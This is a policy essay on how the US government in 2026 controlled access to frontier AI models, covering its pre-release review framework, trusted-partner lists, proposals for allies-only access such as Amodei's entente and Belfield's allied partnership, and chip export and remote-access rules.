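OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to start with a small group, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The group was around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

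Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's own results are mixed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while writing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. There was no public threshold for government intervention, so outsiders could not tell whether Sol had crossed it.

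OpenAI had accepted the arrangement, but it also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It expected cooperation to be the fastest way to a general release, and it was probably right. On July 8, the administration allowed a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

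OpenAI's case involved no letter, licence or threat of prosecution. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that none was needed, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, because a company that fears a ban will also see cooperation as its fastest route to market.

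### The partner list and the unpublished framework

On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could get advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

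The administration finished the framework required by the June order around the deadline. Officials showed it to industry representatives at the White House on August 4, as CBS News had reported they would in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They did not plan to publish it, and according to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details.

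People who attended the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release instead of early versions.

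It is odd that the review covers hosted models, which their developers could switch off in minutes, but excludes open models, whose weights can never be withdrawn once published. One possible defence is that the best open models are some months behind, so few would reach the threshold, but that will stop being true if they keep improving. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open models.

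The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* that by September, trusted-partner status was one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and there was great confusion over how the programme worked. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

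The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it remained secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). It was also unclear whether the framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

The companies meanwhile kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and on November 30 it announced that verified cyber defenders in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

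### The case for a government role

When a developer sells a model that can break into computers, most of the possible victims are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A government is supposed to protect them, and it may know more than any company about what foreign spies are attempting. Lutnick justified the June ban by citing the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The source who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 said the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards.

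In June, the State Department was asked whether the restrictions undermined Pax Silica, an American effort to build a coalition of countries around AI. A representative answered that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies are "not mutually exclusive" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). That is true in general, but it doesn't explain why the June ban applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency.

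Even critics accept part of the case for government intervention, and the dispute is mostly over how the government used its power in 2026. The Center for American Progress thinks that the executive branch may sometimes have to act against a dangerous model, and that the steps against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic wrote on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

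### No public criteria

Nobody outside the process can tell which models it covers, what a developer must do to pass, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might give attackers ideas.

The same reasons don't apply to the rules about who must take the test. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their tests classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Officials would have to update it as models improve. A published threshold would also let Congress and the public see when officials made an exception.

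### Favouritism

When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the administration could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party's campaign early access to a new model but denies it to the other party's. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but secret rules would make them hard to discover if they happened.

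The treatment of Anthropic is the closest real example. Just Security noted that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon led some observers to suspect that Lutnick had singled the company out. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against this, because OpenAI had no such quarrel. But the government treated the two companies differently, sending Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties after it had released its models and OpenAI a request before it released GPT-5.6.

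The difference could have innocent explanations. Amazon's report concerned Anthropic's model, and OpenAI had shown officials its plans in advance, though Anthropic had also worked with the government before its launch. The record doesn't show that the administration punished Anthropic on purpose, but the administration has published too little to rule it out.

### Unpredictability and delay

To follow the rules, a developer has to know them before it launches a model. Fable 5 reportedly had the government's approval and lost it within three days. Anthropic argued that no company could meet the standard behind the ban, since people can get past every known safeguard in some narrow way. It wrote that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if officials withdrew a model each time this happened. Commerce has not applied such a standard since, but it hasn't publicly ruled out doing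 so.

A company in Toronto that built its product on Fable 5 had no warning and could not apply for an exception, because only Anthropic could request a licence. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even ones with worse products, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. American developers would then lose some of the revenue that pays for their next models.

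The restrictions also did not slow the development of new models. The blogger thezvi points out in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that OpenAI could keep working on its next model while the public waited for GPT-5.6. He estimated that American models were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month approval process would cut the lead to seven months for ordinary customers but not for OpenAI's own researchers. He thought a few weeks of review would do little harm, because developers need some of that time for other preparations anyway, but that delays of several months would be much worse.

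### What binds companies, and who can buy from abroad

No federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before it releases a model. Compliance with the June order is voluntary, and Commerce has withdrawn the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary export law still applies, so a developer can't knowingly supply controlled technology to Chinese military intelligence. Companies have also made their own commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to give the government early access.

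In practice, the threat of another letter probably matters more than any of these. Commerce has shown that it can take a product off the market on a Friday evening, and a company would lose weeks of sales before a judge decided whether the letter was lawful. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments has a strong reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse.

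People outside the United States can again buy the strongest models on general sale. In November, the Austrian site news.at reported in *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* that Fable 5.2 was open to all users, including through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. For most purposes, a customer in Vienna now gets the same model as one in Chicago.

Access to Mythos 5.2 is less certain. Foreign organisations can apply, but Anthropic may count their country's laws against them, and US officials help review applications for the model's Specialized tier. A Brazilian electricity company that wants to run break-in tests on its grid therefore needs to satisfy US officials as well as Anthropic.

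Early access is hardest for foreigners to get. The approved list of June 26 included only US organisations, and the administration has not said publicly whether allied governments can become trusted partners. If they can't, an allied country's banks and power companies will have to wait for the general release while their American counterparts are already repairing their systems.

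## The argument for giving access to allies only

An allies-only rule gives friendly countries a powerful AI system and keeps it from rivals. Its supporters don't all mean the same thing by "ally", however. They use the word in four senses:

- a treaty partner, which has promised to help defend the developer's country and expects the same in return
- a democracy, whose voters can remove the government and whose courts can restrain it
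- a reliable trading partner, which supplies or buys things such as chips, minerals and energy and seems unlikely to stop
- a club member, which follows shared rules on AI safety and lets the other members check.

### Who counts as an ally

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) defines US allies as liberal democracies, such as the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. This definition includes some places that have no defence treaty with the United States. Austria and Ireland belong to the EU but not to NATO, and the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980.

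The Trump administration seems to use the trading sense for its Pax Silica coalition. The first six partners were Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the UK, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, joined later. The State Department called it "an indispensable partner" because of its strength in energy and advanced technology, according to an article carried by MEXC.

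Defining allies by treaty could give dictatorships access. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and the government of a similar country today might use a powerful model to spy on its own citizens. A democracy test would exclude that country. A treaty test would also exclude Switzerland, a neutral democracy with no defence treaty. A hospital in Brussels would get access and one in Zurich would not, though the two are equally unlikely to misuse the model.

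All four definitions sort countries, which leaves open how to treat individuals. A Chinese doctor at a German hospital in Munich would have access under a rule based on residence but not under one based on nationality. Anthropic considers who owns a company as well as where it is. Since September 2025 it has refused access to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf. The doctor can therefore use Claude at work, but a German colleague who moves to a Chinese-owned clinic in Munich cannot.

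The right definition of an ally depends on what the rule is supposed to prevent. If it is meant to prevent governments from using AI to repress their people, the Emirates are a doubtful ally and Switzerland a good one. If it is meant to prevent someone from cutting off the supply of chips, a country's form of government hardly matters.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal for an alliance, which he called an entente, in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting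 the same offer than by competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage of the proposal and criticises it.

The argument behind the entente, and behind allies-only access in general, has five premises.

1. Transformative AI will give the countries that have it a decisive advantage over those that don't.
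2. Rival governments would misuse that advantage.
3. Allied governments would not.
4. The allies can keep the system away from their rivals.
5. A lead gives the allies time to make AI safe.

In June 2026 Amodei described the coalition more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against adversaries' AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their own citizens, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with the democracy test, admitting only democracies, and later move towards the club test by admitting countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards.

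Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department banned foreign users the next day, with no exception for democracies.

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He still wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, says his plan has three parts: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ultimately global coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before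 a much stronger model helps build the next one.

### The Allied Public-Private Partnership

Under the entente, companies would keep building their own models. Belfield instead proposes that the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies build one together, in a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership.

His main reason is cost. In 2024 he put the cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the computers costing about ten times as much again. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

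The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, it would build a larger cluster for the next model. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, and private developers would join it or work on smaller models. Belfield considers two ways for the members to use the result.

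| | Central hosting | Transfer to licensed national bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The partnership | The partnership and a licensed company or agency in each country |
| Who serves users | The partnership, through an API | The national body, which can adapt the model to local needs |
| Main security risk | Theft from the central site | Theft, copying or dangerous changes at any of many sites |
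| If the partnership cuts off a member | Access ends at once | The member still has a working copy |

Belfield compares the second route to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations in several countries, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts the fuel. Having a working copy may give a member less independence than it seems to. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed approval. If the partnership issued the approvals, it could still switch off a member's copy.

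He doesn't expect the members to be equals. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which groups allies into three tiers by how much they pay and gives higher tiers more of the technology and earlier access. The computers would be in the United States, under American security, and the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others.

Allies would still have some bargaining power, because the United States needs their help. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity. If the United States excluded them, they could try to start a rival project, though Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. An ally needs clear terms before it contributes. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project,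 but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Belfield rates the allied project better than a private or purely national one on safety, legitimacy and the risk of misuse, but less feasible than either. He accepts that it could reduce the number of leading Western projects from perhaps four to one. Forethought's worry about concentrated power also applies to the allied project.

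### Access in return for commitments

A state might also get advanced chips or the use of a model in exchange for promising to regulate dangerous AI and not pass it on. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were to receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

Under Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for leading AI models. Each chip would have its own identity number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks for chips diverted to other buyers.

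The agreement Belfield describes would vet whole countries for access. If China could qualify by passing the same inspections as Japan, access would no longer be limited to allies. Belfield doesn't expect China to qualify, and writes that the agreement would continue to keep it from competing at the leading edge. But a country has no reason to accept inspections if it can't qualify however well it behaves.

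The form of access affects how far each side can trust the other. With hosted access, the supplier can cut off a country that breaks its promises, but it can also cut one off unfairly. Handing over the weights protects the country from a cut-off but leaves the supplier less able to punish broken promises. A state that gives up its own AI programme in exchange for hosted access takes the greatest risk, because if the supplier's lead becomes decisive, nobody will be able to penalise it for going back on the deal. The two sides can reduce this risk by moving in stages, with the state pausing its programme but not dismantling it while the supplier gradually extends access.

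### Whether a lead would be decisive

Amodei asks readers to imagine 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that nuclear weapons may not protect the weaker side, because powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

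*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics would no longer matter much. For example, a drone design is of little use to a country that can't build the drones.

The actual lead is also far shorter than three years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even at the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic, six or seven months of progress equals only about a year at the old pace. The premise is hard to defend as a description of 2026, though it may become true if AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

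### Misuse by rivals, and by allies

There is good evidence that the Chinese government would misuse powerful AI. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a large scale. It also reports that China's military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Repression has so far needed many human enforcers, some of whom may refuse orders, and AI could remove that limit.

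This is a stronger reason not to sell AI to the Chinese security services than to refuse a hospital in Chengdu. Refusing the hospital also raises the question of what people in excluded countries are owed. Anthropic argues for a wider ban because Chinese companies are under the Communist Party's control and some have used access to American models for distillation. On this view, the hospital loses access because others might exploit theirs.

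The premise that allies would not misuse AI is weaker, and Amodei doesn't fully accept it. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party. He compares them to an immune system, which people need but which can also attack them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an illegal order, but a few people could operate a fully automated force without anyone else's cooperation. He would therefore ban using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, even in democracies.

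Current Affairs objects that Amodei is strengthening a US military whose commander had just invaded a sovereign country. Belfield's answer is to involve several governments, because it would be hard to secretly persuade all of them to support a surprise attack. That seems right for a large military operation, but involving allies does less to stop the US from misusing the model at home, particularly if the US makes the final decisions. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was partly about domestic surveillance.

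Allies can also become enemies. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, which started up in 1967. Iran kept the reactor after the 1979 revolution made it an enemy. An ally given a model's weights would likewise still have them after a change of government.

### Whether exclusion works

Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold, because very few companies can make the best ones. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But NDTV reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

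Models and ideas are harder to contain. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that American companies have already shown to work, and reading researchers' blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these shortcuts. Completely excluding China would therefore roughly double the American lead, but no rule about customer accounts could achieve that, because ideas also spread through published research and conversation.

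Theft would undermine an allies-only rule even more. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had good enough security to reliably stop organised criminals, let alone a state. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, which would give it more extensive access to the leading models than the US government has. If so, the rule would keep out Chinese civilian users, such as a hospital in Chengdu, but not China's security services.

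Another objection is that exclusion pushes a rival to develop its own technology sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing already had the motive, since it launched its main chip programmes years before the American controls. It adds that executives at top Chinese laboratories name a shortage of chips as a main obstacle. This is good evidence that the controls hurt now, but it doesn't show that China would have tried equally hard without them. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump has been willing to sell, in order to build up its own industry. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and benefits when they can't get chips.

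### What a lead can buy

Supporters say that a comfortable lead over China would let American developers be more careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also expect a longer lead to strengthen the American position in international negotiations.

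Tegmark considers this a delusion. He argues that if the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because he thinks developers will build AGI before they know how to control it, so the winner would lose too. He wants countries to develop AI tools that people can control, and to hold back AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety.

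Amodei now wants the coalition to scale more slowly than it could, which answers part of this objection. But a coalition that seeks the largest possible lead still gives China a reason to hurry. A lead over China also does not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from racing each other, which is presumably why Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate.

How much caution a lead allows depends on how developers use it. If Chinese progress continued at the same speed, a 90-day wait would use up almost half of a lead of six or seven months. ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the lead by less than this. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months of progress by following American ones. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits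 on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

A lead could also make conflict more likely. Belfield thinks a rival that can't win would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten to retaliate. Retaliation could range from espionage and sanctions to military strikes. China already has a strong economic weapon, because it can restrict the rare earths needed for American missiles and drones. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to slow AI if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. The state newspaper China Daily has compared coordination among American AI companies to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* in Tom's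 Hardware.

Belfield thinks an allied project could reassure rivals better than a purely American one, because it would have to tell its members when it planned to train a model and could share some of this information with rivals. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, wants rivals and poorer countries to help write the rules. An engineered virus would spread to members and non-members alike, and inspectors need to see inside the countries where the dangerous work is happening. A coalition can start without its rivals but needs their consent to inspect them. Ryan acknowledges that agreeing on rules with these countries is difficult. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

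### A middle power's choice

Allies have their own reasons to hesitate. Suppose the United States guarantees hosted access to the best American models to a middle power, meaning a country with a substantial economy but no leading AI developer. That country could accept, build a weaker model of its own, or do both and use its own model for essential services such as hospitals and the power grid. Assume the yearly results, after costs, are as follows.

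| Choice | Year with normal access | Year in which the supplier cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | $8 billion gain | $12 billion loss |
| Own model only | $3 billion gain | $3 billion gain |
| Both | $6.5 billion gain | $1 billion loss |

Hosted access alone is best on average if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 12%. Between 12% and about 47%, the country should have both hosted access and its own model. Above that, it should rely entirely on its own model.

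Reliance on the supplier tends to grow. If companies and public services build more of their work around the hosted model, a cut-off might cost $30 billion instead of $12 billion. Hosted access alone would then be the best choice only if the chance of a cut-off were below 5%.

The supplier can also profit from the country's dependence without ever cutting it off. With hosted access alone, a cut-off would make the country $20 billion worse off, so it might concede almost that much in a dispute over trade or military bases to avoid one. With its own model as a backup, the country would be $7.5 billion worse off, so it would have less reason to make concessions even in years without a cut-off.

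The value of the guarantee depends on who gives it. A promise from Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. A treaty with a long notice period would be better, and a copy of the weights held by a licensed national body would be better still. A country that makes something the United States badly needs, as the Netherlands does, can also threaten to withhold it if it loses access.

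Almost no middle power can match the best American models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and doubts that scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars each will make much difference. It advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. This is close to the third row of the table. Some governments have already started to build their own capacity. France is developing domestic AI computing for its researchers and companies, according to Lawfare.

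Instead of training its own backup model, the country could download open weights and run them on its own machines, where no foreign government could switch them off. But the best open models are Chinese, and in a US test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The country would also depend on Chinese companies for new versions, and Anthropic reports that these companies seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

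## How states have separated friends from others in practice

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models, from the United States to anywhere in the world. The rule exempted 18 countries it treated as allies from much of this requirement. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

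### Quotas for the countries in between

Buyers in the 18 countries could import as many chips as they liked, unless their parent company was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials would normally refuse licences for the embargoed countries, of which there were more than 20, including Russia and Iran. Every other country got a quota.

The rule set quotas in total processing performance (TPP), US regulators' measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the default quota was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could get up to twice as much.

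Data-centre operators could exceed the national quota if US officials approved their security. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that an approved operator from one of these countries could get more than six times its country's quota. American and allied operators could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

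The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would presume approval for the 18 allies and denial for everyone else. A company in Paris would probably have got a licence for its own copy of such a model, while one in Warsaw probably would not have.

The list doesn't match any of the usual definitions of an ally. It left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, which belong to NATO, but included Ireland, which is neutral. Israel and India also got quotas, although both are democracies with close ties to Washington. Officials had looked for shared security interests and measures to stop chips from being passed on, criteria that left them a lot of room for judgment.

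### Why nobody enforced the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Older controls on chips for China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

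National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how BIS, the export-control office, dropped its old rule before it had a new one. The administration took 18 months to issue a replacement. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

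BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The repeal also deleted the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government therefore has detailed standing rules for AI chips but no longer has a rule specifically for weights.

### When renting a chip counts as receiving it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the old rule and created a new one. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers companies operating elsewhere if their parent company is based in one of these countries.

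The threshold is 12 million TPP, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it. BIS adds up the chips that all such customers use, including across data centres that work as one system.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s. It can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold of 12 million TPP, but it needs a licence if it rents 400 each to two Chinese companies, a total of 800. A smaller data centre can need a licence for renting out fewer chips. If it has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, it stays below the threshold but needs a licence because that company uses more than half of its computing power. BIS says that a rule from 2023 already covers this case.

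BIS now says the 2023 rule has always applied to chips that a data centre runs mainly for a Chinese company, a reading that surprised the industry. It advises violators to report themselves. Yet a news report reposted in HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes renting chips in Southeast Asia to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as legal until November 16, 2026.

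Treating rental like shipping changes who has to obey the rules and for how long. A seller used to ask mainly where a chip was going and who was buying it, but now it has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use.

The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre installs chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use can require a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. An operator can stop renting at any time, so the requirement gives the US government some control over chips it could not physically recover.

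The rule may also affect hosted models. Holland & Knight notes that BIS counts computing power rented to a customer outside China if that customer uses it to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. A Dutch start-up that rents chips in Thailand could therefore create a licensing problem for the company it rents from by selling model access to a Shanghai company.

The rule has two notable gaps. Data centres may rent any number of chips to Chinese companies for systems that only recommend products or content, as long as the seller reports the arrangement. A Chinese online shop could use them to suggest shoes but not to run a chatbot. The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Texas.

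BIS may not have the legal power to do all this, for much the same reasons that lawyers doubted Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing power is not an export, and had supported the bill on remote access, which Congress has not passed. The law firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

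### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that Amazon can install in Singapore without one. Amazon would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

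Officials had in mind the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspected it of diverting some to China. Days after issuing the rule, the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. BIS can add more countries to the licensing list, and it warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls.

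The concern about Chinese access is hard to reconcile with the chip sales to China that Washington was approving. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about 18 times the number of H100s in the Diffusion Rule's default quota for a country like Poland, though some of the approved chips may be less powerful than an H100.

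The administration can reply that licensing lets it choose the buyers and hold back the newest chips, which it can't do when chips are smuggled or rented without being reported. This is a reason to require licences in Malaysia, but it doesn't explain why officials approved so many licences for China while trying to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

### Exporting complete AI systems

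The US government also promoted some exports while restricting others. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Commerce now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

The programme works through consortia, groups of companies that together offer everything a foreign customer needs. A package must include chips and data centres, data preparation, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the main conditions:

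- The leading company must be American.
- At least 51% of the value of the hardware should normally come from the United States.
- American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company that owns the models. An open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American company adapts and supports it.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be under Chinese control, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model.

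A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only for packages sold in its home country. For example, Mistral, the French AI developer, could provide the models for a package sold in France but not in Germany.

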